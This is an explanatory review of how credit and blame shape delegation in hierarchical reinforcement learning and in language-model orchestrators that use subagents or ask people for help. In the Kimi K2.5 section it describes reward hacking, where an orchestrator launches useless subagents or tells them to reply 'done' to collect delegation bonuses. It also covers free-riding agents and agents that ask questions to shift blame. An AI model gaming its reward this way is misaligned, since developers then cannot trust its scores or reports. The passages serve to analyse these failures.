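Full credit and blame cause trouble when manager and worker are learning at the same time. An untrained worker fails even when its orders are good. Kreidieh, Berseth and colleagues (2019) point out in *Inter-Level Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* that the manager then can't tell whether a subgoal was a poor choice or the worker was unable to reach it.

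*Feudal Reinforcement Learning* (Dayan and Hinton, 1993) was an early proposal to reward workers only for obeying their managers. A worker is rewarded for reaching its subgoal even if the subgoal was a mistake, and gets nothing for missing it even if it happens to achieve what the manager wanted. Under this rule, if the shop's agent told a colleague to refund the cancelled card, the colleague would get full credit for doing so and none for spotting the problem and paying into a bank account instead. But the rule lets workers become competent at small tasks before the system has ever reached its main goal.

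The manager's side of the rule matters more for delegation. In Dayan and Hinton's maze, the program updated a manager's estimates only after moves that carried out the orders given at every lower level. Managers, they wrote, should learn only "from the fruits of the honest labour of sub-managers". A bad order therefore counts against the manager if the worker obeyed it, while disobedience counts against the worker. The manager learns which orders bring reward when workers carry them out, but much less about how often workers do so. This would be a risky way to estimate the value of transferring a case to a colleague who ignores half the case notes.

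In a 32-by-32 maze, the feudal system was slower at first than ordinary reinforcement learning because it wasted many moves on orders that couldn't work. Later it learned much faster, and the same pattern appeared after Dayan and Hinton moved the goal. They made little effort to tune either system, so the size of the advantage doesn't mean much.

### Changing the order on record

*Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Nachum, Lee and colleagues, 2018) presents HIRO, a method for dealing with a worker that keeps changing. To reduce the practice needed, the program stores past attempts and trains on them repeatedly. But a stored attempt records what an order led to when an older version of the worker carried it out.

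Suppose the manager of a simulated four-legged robot ordered it to move five metres ahead, and the clumsy worker covered only two. Once the worker has improved, the same order would move the robot the full five metres, so the old record makes the order look worse than it is. HIRO therefore changes the recorded order but leaves the recorded reward the same. It considers ten candidates: the original order, the movement that actually took place, and eight random variations on that movement. It keeps the one that makes the worker's old actions most probable under the worker's current policy, which here would probably be an order to move about two metres.

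The manager still receives the entire reward, good or bad, but the subgoal held responsible for it can change. Once the worker has improved enough to avoid a past failure, that failure no longer counts against the ambitious subgoal that led to it. If the worker hasn't improved, the original subgoal may still be the best match for the worker's actions, in which case the failure counts against it as before. The manager therefore learns to set subgoals that suit the worker's current ability.

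After up to ten million steps of training, HIRO's best policies reached the end of a maze 99% of the time. They succeeded 92% of the time when the robot had to push a block out of its way, and 66% when it had to push a block into a chasm and walk across. Training without relabelling also did quite well on the easier tasks but clearly worse than HIRO on the two with blocks.

Nachum and colleagues also tried a simpler remedy, which was to train the worker alone for two million steps and freeze it before training the manager. This beat the full method on an easy task, gathering apples while avoiding bombs. It did worse on the harder navigation tasks because the worker could no longer learn the skills that later stages needed. Freezing the worker makes it easier to judge, but limits the manager to the skills the worker already has.

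### Forgiving a miss, and testing for it

Levy, Platt and colleagues (2017) developed Hierarchical Actor-Critic (HAC) independently of HIRO at about the same time, and described it in *Learning Multi-Level Hierarchies with Hindsight*. HAC compensates for the worker's failures more fully than HIRO does. When the worker misses a subgoal, HAC replaces the recorded subgoal with the state the worker actually reached, so the manager trains as if the worker always reached its subgoals.

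In a simple example, a robot stands at square 0 of a corridor with a flag at square 12. For each order from the manager, the worker gets at most five moves of one square each. The manager receives a score of −1 for an order that ends short of the flag and 0 for one that ends on it.

| Robot at | Manager orders | Robot reaches | Entries in the manager's record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 3 | from 0, ordered 3: −1 |
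| 3 | 12, as a test | 7 | from 3, ordered 7: −1; from 3, ordered 12: −5 |
| 7 | 12 | 12 | from 7, ordered 12: 0 |

The first miss brings the manager no extra penalty. The manager set square 5 as the subgoal, the worker reached square 3, and HAC records this as a success with square 3 as the subgoal. The second miss came on a subgoal that HAC had picked for a test. In a test, the worker must follow its learned policy exactly, without the random moves it otherwise makes to explore. If it misses, the manager gets a penalty equal to the maximum number of moves, which is 5 here. HAC tests about 30% of subgoals.

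From square 3, ordering 7 is worth −1, since the next order ends on the flag and scores 0. Ordering 12 directly is worth −5, so the manager learns to order 7 first. Without the test, the record would contain nothing about ordering 12 from square 3, because no worker can cover nine squares in five moves. The manager's estimate for that order would be a guess, perhaps an optimistic one based on the 0 for ordering 12 from square 7.

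Some subgoals are within five moves but still too hard for the current worker. From square 0, ordering 5 would be worth −2 with a perfect worker, the same as ordering 3. If a quarter of the entries for ordering 5 are failed tests, its value drops to 0.75 × (−2) + 0.25 × (−5) = −2.75. The manager then prefers 3 until the worker improves and starts passing the tests. An order therefore loses much less value when the worker is inexperienced than when the order is impossible.

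Levy and colleagues also tried penalizing the manager less and more than this. With no tests, managers always learned to set subgoals that the worker couldn't reach in time. When every miss brought a penalty, including misses caused by the worker's random moves, performance was also much worse, probably because managers became too cautious. Suppose the worker has five moves, one move in five is random, and half of those go the wrong way. Even a perfect worker will then miss a square five steps away 41% of the time, but a square three steps away only 7% of the time, so the manager can avoid most penalties by setting closer subgoals.

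This is good evidence that the blame a delegator receives changes what it delegates, and the errors go in the directions that the refund arithmetic predicts. It doesn't show that blame changes how often a delegator delegates, because HAC's manager can't move the robot itself, so a penalty can only make it ask for smaller pieces of work.

Researchers have not settled whether HAC or HIRO treats failure better. Levy and colleagues found that HAC clearly beat HIRO on three simulated robot tasks, but HAC also had another technique for learning from missed goals, so relabelling may not explain the difference. *Guided Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Model-based Rollout* (2023) compared the two relabelling methods on a maze and found that both sped up learning, but HIRO's did better.

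Kreidieh and colleagues let the developer choose how much the worker's performance matters to the manager. Their method, CHER, adds a fraction of the worker's own score to the manager's:

manager's objective = task reward + λ × worker's score for reaching its subgoals

With λ at 0, this is the ordinary set-up. A higher λ penalizes the manager more for setting subgoals that its worker can't reach, on top of any effect those subgoals have on the task. The experiments used λ between 0.005 and 0.02. The two scores may be on different scales, so these values can't be read as 0.5% to 2% of the blame. On a simulated highway where some cars were automated, CHER raised average speeds by smoothing out stop-and-go traffic. The other methods did no better than leaving all the driving to humans.

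Tomašev and colleagues complain that hierarchical reinforcement learning has no explicit way to handle a worker's failure. That's a little unfair to HAC, which tests for such failures during training. But it's reasonable for the trained system, which just gives the next order from wherever the robot ended up and has no other worker to send.

### Sharing the reward but not the cost

In all these designs, the manager's default score covers everything that happens on the task. A recent design splits the bill instead. Lu, Mudireddy and colleagues (2026), in *History Matters*, treat delegation as one of the actions open to each member of a group of AI agents. An agent can do the task, pass it on or do nothing, and its reward is

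Rᵢ = αR − βCᵢ

R is the task reward, which is the same for every agent. Cᵢ is the agent's own cost, and α and β put the two on a common scale. An agent's cost is highest when it does the task, lower when it delegates the task, and zero when it does nothing.

Under this rule, a delegate's failure counts fully against the agent, because R falls for everyone, but the delegate's effort doesn't lower the agent's score. Suppose the shop scores its agent and a colleague this way, with α and β both 1. Each gets 80% of refunds right, so R averages 4 whoever does the job. This time, the shop counts the colleague's effort separately. Handling a refund takes 2 points off the agent's score for computing or 6 off the colleague's for working time, and a transfer takes 1 off the agent's. The agent scores 4 − 2 = 2 if it keeps the case and 4 − 1 = 3 if it passes it on. It therefore passes the case on to gain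 1 point, even though the colleague loses 6.

The agent will even accept slightly worse results. It gains from a transfer as long as R falls by less than 1, so it would pass refunds to a colleague who gets only 77% right. This distortion is much smaller than the one from assigning no blame at all, which led the agent to delegate to anybody above 50%. But it grows with the agent's own costs. If the refund took the agent 8 in computing, it would gain from transferring to anyone above about 57%.

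Lu and colleagues remove this motive by training for the sum of all the agents' rewards. For the shop, keeping the case then scores 4 + 4 − 2 = 6 and passing it on scores 4 + 4 − 1 − 6 = 1, so the case stays with the agent. The colleague's time counts no matter who decides to spend it. (The sum also counts the task reward once for each agent. In a bigger group, quality would outweigh cost more heavily unless the developer lowered α.)

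Their main experiments used school mathematics problems and three language models: Nemotron 3 Ultra, which got about 97% of a development set right, and two small Llama models, which got 85% and 54%. The researchers set higher prices for the stronger models. A single central program learned where to send each question, while the models themselves learned nothing, so no model had a score of its own to protect. The program earned 1 for a correct answer, paid for the model's work plus a 5% fee for each handoff, and lost 1 if three attempts at a question failed.

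The first experiment arranged the models in a chain, with Ultra at the top. Over episodes of 32 questions, the trained program scored 27.6 on average, compared with 23.9 for sending everything to Ultra. It cost less per episode ($0.033 versus $0.063) and got more questions right (98.2% versus 97.1%). It relied mostly on the middle model, used Ultra for a fair share of attempts, and hardly ever used the weakest. Since each dollar counts as 100 points in the reward, the lower cost accounts for about 3.0 of the 3.7 extra points.

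The gain in accuracy needs careful interpretation because the researchers had stored one answer per model for each question, so asking Ultra again after a wrong answer returned the same wrong answer. The trained program could try another model instead because the test marked each answer immediately. An agent handling real refunds would rarely find out so quickly that a delegate was wrong.

Results were worse than with the chain when any model could pass work to any other and several could answer the same question. The program trained under these looser rules scored 25.2 at $0.043 per episode, with 96.1% of answers correct, while the program trained on the chain scored 28.7 on the same questions at $0.024. Sending everything to Ultra under the looser rules scored 23.3. The looser arrangement sometimes meant paying for several models to answer one question.

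Neither experiment shows selfish agents over-delegating, because all the penalties went into one score. In a separate test, Lu and colleagues gave two simple learning agents private scores. The agents took turns deciding whether to help each other. Helping lowered the helper's score by 1 and raised the other's by 100. After 5,000 episodes, both always refused and scored 0. When each agent could pay the other a token for its help, both helped on all ten of their turns and scored 990 each. But the rules required an agent that received a token to help, so the agents learned to pay for help. The test doesn't show whether they would have learned to accept the work freely.

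Private costs can therefore give a delegator a reason to pass work on and the delegate a reason to refuse it. But a human colleague who receives transferred refunds as part of the job may not be able to refuse them.

### When the worker is a person

Many of these techniques assume that training will improve the worker. HAC can avoid penalizing a missed subgoal because the worker is still practising and will probably reach it later. People learn too, but the developer can't update them to fit the orders they receive. If the shop's colleague has no authority to pay into a bank account, an agent that never penalizes the failed request will keep overvaluing it. A person is most like HIRO's frozen worker, whose limits the manager has to learn.

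HIRO's relabelling can't be used with a human colleague, because it needs the probability that the current worker would have taken each past action, and nobody can compute that for a person. HAC's version needs only the outcome. If the agent asked for a refund and the colleague issued a gift card, the program could record a successful request for a gift card. The agent might learn something useful about what the colleague tends to do, but the shop would need to keep the original request somewhere else, or its records would never show the colleague's mistakes.

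HAC's tests are also hard to copy with human workers. The tests switch off the worker's random moves, so that a miss is evidence about the subgoal, but a developer can't switch off the ordinary variation in a person's performance. A developer who penalizes the agent for every human failure is doing what Levy and colleagues did when they penalized every miss, and might likewise get an agent that asks people only for small, safe things. Unlike HAC's manager, the shop's agent could also stop asking and do the work itself.

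Delay also affects the agent's score. If the discount is 0.99 per minute and the colleague takes an hour, the result counts for only 55% of its value, whether good or bad, which is like setting the credit and blame shares both to 0.55. With the colleague who gets 90% of refunds right, equal shares had to reach about 0.71 before the agent would delegate, so the agent keeps a case it should pass on. The agent can also transfer cases it should keep if successes register when the colleague closes the case but failures register only when the customer complains weeks later. Discounting then shrinks the blame much more than the credit, which favours transfers.

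Training also takes a lot of practice. HIRO needed millions of steps, and even the mathematics experiments of Lu and colleagues used 32,000 questions in each training run. If a refund takes ten minutes, one colleague would need more than two and a half years of full-time work to handle 32,000 refunds, and the shop couldn't start over with customers who received wrong ones. Developers will be tempted to train against simulated people instead, and the agent will then learn how often the simulated people fail rather than how often real people do.

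In *Optimizing Delegation in Collaborative Human-AI Hybrid Teams*, Fuchs, Passarella and Conti (2024) use reinforcement learning to train a manager that chooses whether a simulated human driver or an automated one should control a car. Both drivers are fully trained beforehand and do not change. The manager steps in only when the car breaks a limit, such as getting too close to another vehicle, and then chooses who drives next, which may be the same driver again. Its reward balances the team's performance against a penalty each time it steps in. In some cases, the team performed up to 187% as well as its better driver did alone.

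The developer can penalize the manager more for some violations than for others, for example more for closeness than for speeding. Fuchs and colleagues didn't make the penalty depend on whether the human or the automated driver was in control, but doing so would be a small change to their set-up. Counting how often the manager then chose the human would come close to the missing experiment, although the human would be simulated.

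## Training language-model orchestrators to use subagents

Managers in hierarchical reinforcement learning mostly have to delegate, so training can only change what they ask for. A language-model orchestrator can often do the job itself, so training can also change how often it delegates. The clearest published case is Moonshot AI's model Kimi K2.5. *Kimi K2.5* (Kimi Team, 2026) describes how reinforcement learning was used to teach the model when to start subagents and what to give them. The model delegates only to AI systems and has no tool for reaching a person.

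Suppose the shop wants a list of 30 furniture suppliers' return policies. The orchestrator can search the web, read pages and run code, so it could look up all 30 itself. To delegate, it has one tool that creates a subagent with a name and a written role, and another that assigns that subagent a task. The orchestrator might create three subagents, give each ten suppliers, and let them work at the same time. Each subagent sends back one message when it finishes, and the orchestrator combines the three messages into a list.

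The Kimi Team call their method Parallel-Agent Reinforcement Learning. The orchestrator makes several attempts at each training task. The algorithm compares each attempt's reward with the average reward for those attempts, then updates only the orchestrator. The subagents run on fixed copies of the model from earlier in its training, and the algorithm treats their messages as part of the environment, like search results. To save computing, the team began with small subagent models and later moved to larger ones.

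They froze the subagents because the final answer is poor evidence of how well each one did. If one subagent reports a wrong policy and the orchestrator catches the mistake, the list is still right, and rewarding all three subagents would reinforce the error. If the orchestrator misses it, the list is wrong, and penalizing all three would discourage the two that did well. Freezing also avoids the problem that HIRO's relabelling addressed, that delegates change while the orchestrator is learning to use them.

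The orchestrator gets full credit and blame for how its subagents' work affects the final answer. It is not penalized for subagent mistakes that it catches, so it has a reason to check their work.

### Bonuses for delegating

The reward for one attempt is

r = r_perf + λ₁ · r_parallel + λ₂ · r_finish

The first term, r_perf, scores the final result. The second rewards the orchestrator for starting subagents, and the third rewards it when they finish their assigned subtasks. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set the size of these two bonuses, and the team reduced both weights to zero over the course of training.

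The first bonus exists because a new orchestrator delegates badly. It may write vague instructions or lose track of the subagents' results. If it scores better alone, training makes it delegate less, so it gets less practice. The Kimi Team call the result *serial collapse*, in which the orchestrator settles into working alone even on jobs it could learn to split well. The team's launch announcement describes this as a common failure.

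Some invented numbers show what each term does. Suppose an untrained orchestrator gets 50% of answers right alone and 40% when it splits the work. It can also start a few subagents with nothing useful to do and answer alone, which again gets 50% right. It earns 0.2 for starting subagents and up to another 0.2 depending on the share of subtasks they finish, which is 90% for real subtasks and 25% for pointless ones.

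| What the reward includes | Work alone | Start useless subagents | Split the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Right answers and the starting bonus | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Right answers and both bonuses | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Right answers only, after practice | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.70 |

With no bonus, splitting the work scores worst, so the orchestrator stops doing it. The starting bonus makes splitting score better than working alone, but launching useless subagents scores even higher. The Kimi Team call this *spurious parallelism* and class it as *reward hacking*, which means scoring well by exploiting a flaw in the reward instead of doing what the developer wanted. The finishing bonus makes real splitting score highest. Once practice has raised the success rate of splitting to 70%, it scores highest without any bonus.

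The finishing bonus is only a partial defence, because an orchestrator could tell its useless subagents to reply with the word "done". All of them would finish, and the trick would score 0.90. How well the bonus works depends on what counts as finishing a subtask, and the team didn't publish a definition.

Both bonuses have to shrink to zero because they reward delegation whether or not it helps. Suppose the orchestrator answers an easy question correctly 95% of the time when it works alone and 90% of the time when it splits the work. With both bonuses, splitting scores 1.28 and working alone scores 0.95. The starting bonus has the same fault as the flat reward for transfers in the refund example, but it is temporary. Removing it too soon can bring back serial collapse, so the team reduced it gradually. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*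 (Zhang, 2026), a survey of how developers train teams of AI agents, found no theory of how fast such bonuses should shrink.

#### Counting only the slowest subagent

The team also limited how long an attempt could take, using a measure they call Critical Steps:

Critical Steps = Σ over stages of ( S_main + max S_sub )

A stage is one action by the orchestrator and the work of any subagents it starts. S_main is the number of steps the orchestrator takes, usually one, and max S_sub is the number the slowest subagent takes in that stage.

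Suppose the orchestrator takes one step to start its three subagents, which need 10, 12 and 30 steps to look up their suppliers. It then takes one step to write the list. The first stage counts as 1 + 30 = 31 and the second as 1, for a total of 32, although the agents took 54 steps in all. If the orchestrator splits the slowest subagent's suppliers between two subagents that need 15 steps each, the total drops to 17. Adding five subagents that each repeat ten steps of another subagent's work would leave the total at 17.

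Under this measure, the orchestrator therefore gains nothing from useless subagents, but it isn't penalized for them either. The measure penalizes delay but doesn't count most of the work. Lu and colleagues' agents had a similar reason to delegate too much, because a delegate's effort didn't lower the delegator's score.

The training tasks also favoured delegation. The team wrote tasks that one agent would struggle to finish within its limits on steps and tool calls, such as searching many independent sources or reading a large number of documents. The team never instructed the orchestrator to use subagents, but it would often fail these tasks without them.

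### What the training achieved

On BrowseComp, a set of difficult research questions that require web browsing, K2.5 got 78.4% right with subagents and 60.6% alone. On WideSearch, which asks for large collections of facts, subagents raised its score from 72.7% to 79.0%. The second-largest gain, from 41.6% to 58.3%, came on the company's own test, which it designed to suit parallel work. The Kimi Team also found that the orchestrator reached a given score on WideSearch 3 to 4.5 times faster than a single agent, and the speedup grew as the target score rose.

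The BrowseComp comparison overstates how much the subagents help. A model can hold only a limited amount of text at once, and the single agent failed any question on which it reached that limit. When the team let it discard its history and continue, it scored 74.9%, 3.5 points below the system with subagents. That system could also do more work, since each subagent could take up to 100 steps.

Parallel work and accuracy both increased steadily during training while the bonuses shrank, which suggests that delegation was useful on these tasks. But the limit on critical steps and the choice of tasks also pushed the orchestrator toward delegating, and the team published no run without the bonuses. They also didn't publish the bonuses' weights, how quickly they reduced them, the formula for either bonus, or how much compute the subagents used. Their account of serial collapse and useless subagents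 is believable, since developers would be unlikely to add two bonuses to fix problems they hadn't seen, but they gave no measurements of how often either problem occurred.

### Learning from one final reward

Once the bonuses are gone, the orchestrator has to learn from the final result whether starting a subagent was worthwhile. Zhang argues that the result alone can't show this. If the orchestrator starts a subagent to check a supplier's policy and the list turns out right, the list might have been right anyway, and there is no run of the same attempt without the subagent to compare it with.

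Averaging over many attempts doesn't necessarily help. Suppose the orchestrator uses subagents only for hard questions, where they raise its success rate from 30% to 40%, and answers easy questions by itself with 90% success. Attempts with subagents then fail much more often than attempts without them, even though the subagents help.

A fair comparison between using subagents and not using them requires trying both from the same starting point. K2.5's training allows some of these comparisons because the orchestrator attempts each task several times, and some attempts may use subagents while others don't. But when the orchestrator almost always makes the same choice, there is little to compare, which helps explain why an orchestrator in serial collapse has trouble getting out of it.

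*E³-Orch* (2026) describes a more direct method, which branches at the orchestrator's decisions during a training run and tries alternatives. It scores each alternative on performance, cost, and whether the plan is complete enough to carry out. Like Kimi's method, it trains only the orchestrator.

Declining to delegate is especially hard to reward because it leaves no subagent's work to evaluate. In the literature up to 4 May 2026, Zhang found no method that assigned credit for the decision not to start a subagent. Zhang also found none that trained an orchestrator to decide when to stop, so runs ended when an outside check accepted the answer or when they reached the step limit.

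#### Long runs

Longer runs give weaker evidence about whether each decision was good. If the only reward comes at the end, every decision in the run shares it. According to Kimi, K2.5 can use up to 100 subagents and 1,500 tool calls on a single task.

Suppose half of all attempts succeed. If one decision changes the chance of success by 20 percentage points, a developer needs about 50 attempts with each choice to detect the difference at two standard errors. In a run with hundreds of decisions, a typical decision might change the chance by only 2 points. Detecting that difference would take about 5,000 attempts with each choice.

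Zhang makes the general argument informally and doesn't claim a particular rate. Some decisions also matter much more than others. One message pointing out that a plan can't work may save a run of 1,500 steps, yet simple training methods give it the same credit as a routine message. Most of the academic experiments in Zhang's survey used runs of 10 to 100 steps, so they may make the problem look easier than it is for a system like K2.5.

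### Sharing credit too widely or too narrowly

Training the subagents as well creates another difficulty, *free-riding*, in which some agents contribute little and rely on others. Suppose all the agents that compile the supplier list learn from the final reward. One subagent returns an empty list, the orchestrator fills the gap, and the answer is right. The idle subagent gets as much reward as the others, so training makes idleness more likely. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025) describes free-riding as a persistent problem for both language models and older kinds of learning agents. One remedy, proposed in *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025), is to reward each agent according to how much its presence improves the team's result.

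Kimi's frozen subagents can't learn to free-ride, though like HIRO's frozen worker they can't improve either.

Crediting too few agents can be just as damaging. *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (2026) tests this in a cooking game with two simulated chefs, one of whom supplies what the other needs. The chefs learned to cooperate when both received credit for intermediate steps. Crediting only the chef who carried out the step reduced the average score from about 66 to 0.4 under one reward design and from about 68 to 0.4 under another.

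This result is good evidence for the refund model's prediction that an agent with no share of the credit won't write case notes. But the experiment was small, with only two agents, and the effect arises only when each agent learns from its own reward. If both learn from a single team reward, dividing the credit differently changes nothing.

### Whether delegating is worth the cost

Even a well-trained orchestrator may use subagents that the principal would be better off without. In *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026) compared an agent working alone with a main agent that could start up to 20 subagents. The agents had to build complete programs, each scored by the share of hidden tests it passed. Most runs used Codex, OpenAI's coding software, with three generations of the company's GPT Sol models.

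In 30 randomly chosen tasks from ProgramBench, the agent had to rebuild a program it could run but whose code it couldn't see. Subagents raised the average score by 1.2, 1.5 and 4.7 points in the three model generations, at 2.6 to 3.2 times the cost. In 30 tasks from NL2Repo, where the agent had only a written specification, subagents raised the oldest model's score by 2.9 points at 3.8 times the cost. At equal cost, the agent did as well or better without subagents.

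These differences are small compared with the variation between runs. With the oldest model, two runs of the same set-up on the same ProgramBench task differed by about 7 points on average. In the newest generation, a single task accounted for 2.5 points of the 4.7-point gain. Every comparison showed a gain, so a small average benefit is likely, but a company would want a stronger reason to spend three times as much.

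With the oldest model, the main agent started subagents in every run, typically seven to ten, although its instructions allowed but did not require this. Other models behaved differently when given the same permission in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding software. Opus 5.5 used 4 to 13 subagents on four ProgramBench tasks and at most two on the other six. Grok 4.6 and MiniMax-M3 never delegated on the two hard tasks where the researchers tried them. How readily an agent delegates evidently depends on the model as well as the task, but the study can't show how much of this comes from rewards in training.

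The choice of delegate also mattered. The oldest Sol model scored lower than the lone agent on both sets of tasks when it delegated to a cheaper, weaker model, and it still cost more.

#### Hard tasks

Subagents helped more on some of the hard tasks. On one, a tool for managing database structures, the oldest model passed 47% of the tests alone and 77% with subagents. But much of the benefit came from extra checking, which doesn't require subagents. The lone agent tended to stop as soon as its own tests passed. When Lyu and colleagues added one sentence telling it to try out the original program thoroughly before starting, it passed 75%. Across 16 hard tasks, this sentence raised the average score by 6.7 points and the cost by 50%, while subagents raised the score by 8.8 points and the cost by 275%. The median gains were lower, at 1.3 and 4.9 points, so a few tasks account for much of both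 averages.

The newest model passed 88% of the tests for the database tool without help, and subagents added only 2 points. Over the 16 hard tasks, the average gain from subagents fell from 8.8 to 6.0 to 2.8 points across the three generations. Lyu and colleagues suggest that newer models check more of their own work, which leaves less for subagents to add. That's plausible, but the trend is less certain than it looks from these averages, because the median gain among the ten hard tasks in the random sample rose over the same generations, from 2.0 to 5.6 to 8.4 points.

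In a few much longer runs, the researchers told the agents to keep working until their time ran out. The team with subagents finished clearly ahead of the lone agent on a program for comparing files, even at equal cost, but finished behind it on a compiler. In one of the compiler runs, the main agent added a check that wrongly rejected any program with an import line. It then ran 27 tests, all on one-line programs, and did not notice the error.

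Delegation failed in another way when a team of agents built a language interpreter. The main agent wrote the core and gave each of nine libraries to a subagent. The lone agent passed 76 tests that the team failed, and 69 of those depended on a connection between the core and two of the libraries that no agent on the team had built. Scoring each subagent on its own library could easily have missed this failure. Whoever divided the work was responsible for it, which is a good reason to hold an orchestrator accountable for the final result.

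How a task divides therefore seems to matter more than its size. Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When to Use Subagents*, represent a run as a network of steps that depend on one another and look for single links whose removal would split the network. Subagents tended to help when runs had a few such links. A single agent often did better when the steps were tightly connected, and adding more agents or layers of delegation didn't reliably help.

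#### Orchestrators that have to delegate

*SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models as orchestrators on 400 problems, including web research, diagnosing software failures, and writing long surveys. The orchestrators couldn't use tools or solve the problems themselves, so the test measures how well a model delegates but not how well it decides whether to delegate. All the orchestrators chose their subagents from the same pool of models.

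Kimi K2.5 ran the most subagents at once but ranked ninth in average accuracy, scoring 32.8 compared with 50.5 for the leader, GPT-5.4. Gemini 3 Flash saved the most time through parallel work while running a more moderate number of subagents. These results show that a model can delegate heavily without delegating well. They don't show that Kimi's training harmed K2.5, because the models differ in many other ways and K2.5 was working in unfamiliar software.

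Spending more money didn't reliably improve results. On five of the eight kinds of task, some cheaper runs came close to the best scores. Another language model rated how well each orchestrator divided the work, assigned it and combined the results, and combining got the lowest ratings.

Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 33.1 as an orchestrator and 23.8 alone. Some of that gain may have come from the abilities of other models in the pool, since it could give them work. Most of the orchestrators have no single-agent score for comparison.

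GPT-5.4 scored higher on all four kinds of task tested when Gao and colleagues gave it notes drawn from earlier runs. The notes covered ways to organise the work, practical tips, and what each subagent model was good at. Its score on finding software faults rose from 10.0 to 16.4. Leaving out the descriptions of the subagent models lowered scores more than leaving out either of the other two kinds of note.

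### When the delegates are people

All these delegates were AI systems, and some of the findings depend on that. Useless delegation could also happen with human delegates, because it comes from the orchestrator's reward. If the shop's agent were rewarded for consulting colleagues, it could learn to send them pointless questions, and rewarding it for answered questions would favour ones that a colleague can answer with "yes". The waste would be worse than with subagents, because a colleague who gets twenty such questions a day will probably stop reading them carefully.

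Serial collapse should also occur when agents can delegate to people, and it could be harder to prevent. An agent would get so little practice with real colleagues that training might well teach it to stop asking them for help before it learned to write a decent request.

A measure like Critical Steps could either encourage an agent to delegate to people or discourage it, depending on what the software counts. If the software counts a message to a colleague as one tool call, an hour of the colleague's work adds only one step to the agent's count. If it counts waiting time, the colleague will nearly always be the slowest delegate, so the agent has a reason to avoid asking. Neither version counts the wages of several people working at once.

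Comparing delegation with its alternatives is also harder when the delegate is a person. A program can return to the same point in a run and try it with and without a subagent, but the shop can't have a colleague handle the same angry customer twice with no memory of the first attempt. Unlike frozen subagents, people can also learn to free-ride. A colleague who notices that the agent quietly repairs incomplete work may start sending back more of it.

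The modest gains in the coding study are poor evidence of what a person would add. The better-performing subagents ran on the same model as the main agent, so they added computing and a fresh start but not the new authority that a manager can supply. The difficulty of combining work is more likely to apply to people too, since human programmers have long had this problem when they divide up a program.

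Bonuses for using subagents can also draw work away from people. In the refund example, with full credit and blame, a subagent that gets 85% of refunds right scores 4.5, and a colleague who gets 90% right scores 6. A bonus of 2 for starting a subagent raises the subagent's score to 6.5. The agent then stops sending these refunds to the colleague, although the shop loses 1.5 on each diverted refund.

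## Rewards and penalties for asking a person for help

When an agent asks the refunds manager a question, it keeps the case, so the developer can still score the result as the agent's own work. The developer mainly has to decide how much to penalize the agent for asking.

Let D be the difference to the shop between a right refund and a wrong one. Here D is 30, because a wrong refund loses 20 and misses a gain of 10. The agent has a chance q of getting the refund right alone and a chance h of getting it right with the manager's answer. The manager's time costs a. The agent should ask when the expected loss from going on alone exceeds the price of the question plus the expected loss that remains afterwards:

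(1 − q)D > a + (1 − h)D

This is the same as q < h − a/D. If the answer raises the chance of success to 95% and the penalty for asking is 1, the agent should ask whenever its own chance is below about 92%. An agent that gets 80% of refunds right expects to lose 6 by going on alone and 2.5 by asking. If the manager is busy and the penalty for asking is 6, the threshold drops to 75%, and the same agent should go on alone.

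The rule serves the shop only if the agent bears the full loss when a refund fails after a question. Suppose the developer charges the agent only a fifth of that loss, reasoning that the manager shares responsibility, and the manager's answers are useless, so the agent succeeds 80% of the time either way. Asking now costs the shop 7 instead of 6, but it costs the agent only 1 + 0.2 × 6 = 2.2. The agent does best by asking, only because asking shifts blame away from it. An approval prompt can have the same effect.

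People also give unhelpful or wrong answers. In *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, Pathak and Krishna (2026) calculate when a simulated robot arm that has failed at a task should ask a person before attempting a repair, rather than act on its own diagnosis. A correct repair carries a penalty of 1, a wrong one adds 10, and a question carries a penalty of 3. The person names the true cause 80% of the time, gives no useful answer 15% of the time, and names a wrong cause 5% of the time. With these penalties, the robot should ask when its own diagnosis has less than a 59% chance of being right. Raising the penalty for a question from 1 to 6 lowers this threshold from 82% to 24%, and at a penalty of 10 the robot should never ask.

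Pathak and Krishna then gave this choice to small open models that can read images, and told them the penalties. The models' rate of asking didn't track the penalty for asking, even when it changed fourfold. Asking would have helped them, since their own diagnoses from camera images were no better than always naming the most common cause. When they asked, they were right 70% to 81% of the time, about as often as the simulated person. Nobody had trained these models on the penalties, so the result suggests that instructions alone may not be enough.

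*When Should AI Agents Ask?* models several agents that share one person. In this model, the best question to answer first depends on all the questions in the queue, so a rule that ranks each agent's question separately will sometimes choose badly. The paper's method estimates how much the tasks in each pair delay each other, and it cut total costs by 18% to 31% on average compared with three common rules for when to ask.

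Agents in that model can also look for the answer themselves. Suppose the shop's records have an even chance of containing the customer's bank details, and each search has a 50% chance of finding them if they are there. The first search has a 25% chance of success, which falls to 17% after one failure and 10% after two, because each failure makes it more likely that the records don't contain the details. The agent should search while the odds are good and then ask. If it has other work to do on the case, it may do better to ask early and do that work while it waits. It can withdraw the question if it finds the answer first.

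### Updating the chance of success during a task

An agent often discovers how hard a case is only after starting it, so its estimated chance of success, q, changes as it works. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) models a small "junior" language model that updates this estimate after every step and can pass the task to a stronger "senior" model at any point. The helper is another model, but the arithmetic would be the same for a person with a known price and success rate.

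The evidence comes from signals such as how unsure the junior model is about its next word. Each signal multiplies the odds of success by the ratio of its frequency in successful attempts to its frequency in failed ones. If the junior succeeds 60% of the time, its odds start at 1.5. A signal that is twice as common in failed attempts halves the odds to 0.75, a 43% chance of success, and a second such signal lowers the chance to 27%. Developers must learn these ratios from past attempts with known results, because a model can be wrong without seeming unsure.

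Let B be the current chance of success, s the cost of each step, and n the number of steps left. If the junior can only hand over now or finish alone, it should hand over when

B < h − a/D + ns/D

This threshold is the earlier one plus the cost of the steps that handing over would save. But the junior can also wait for another step, which may bring evidence that settles the matter. In Shaikh's simulation, where each step had a low cost, a junior following the formula handed over too early, passing on 68% of tasks, and the pair got 93.4% right. Under the best policy, which allows for waiting, the junior passed on 40% and the pair got 96.0% right at a lower cost.

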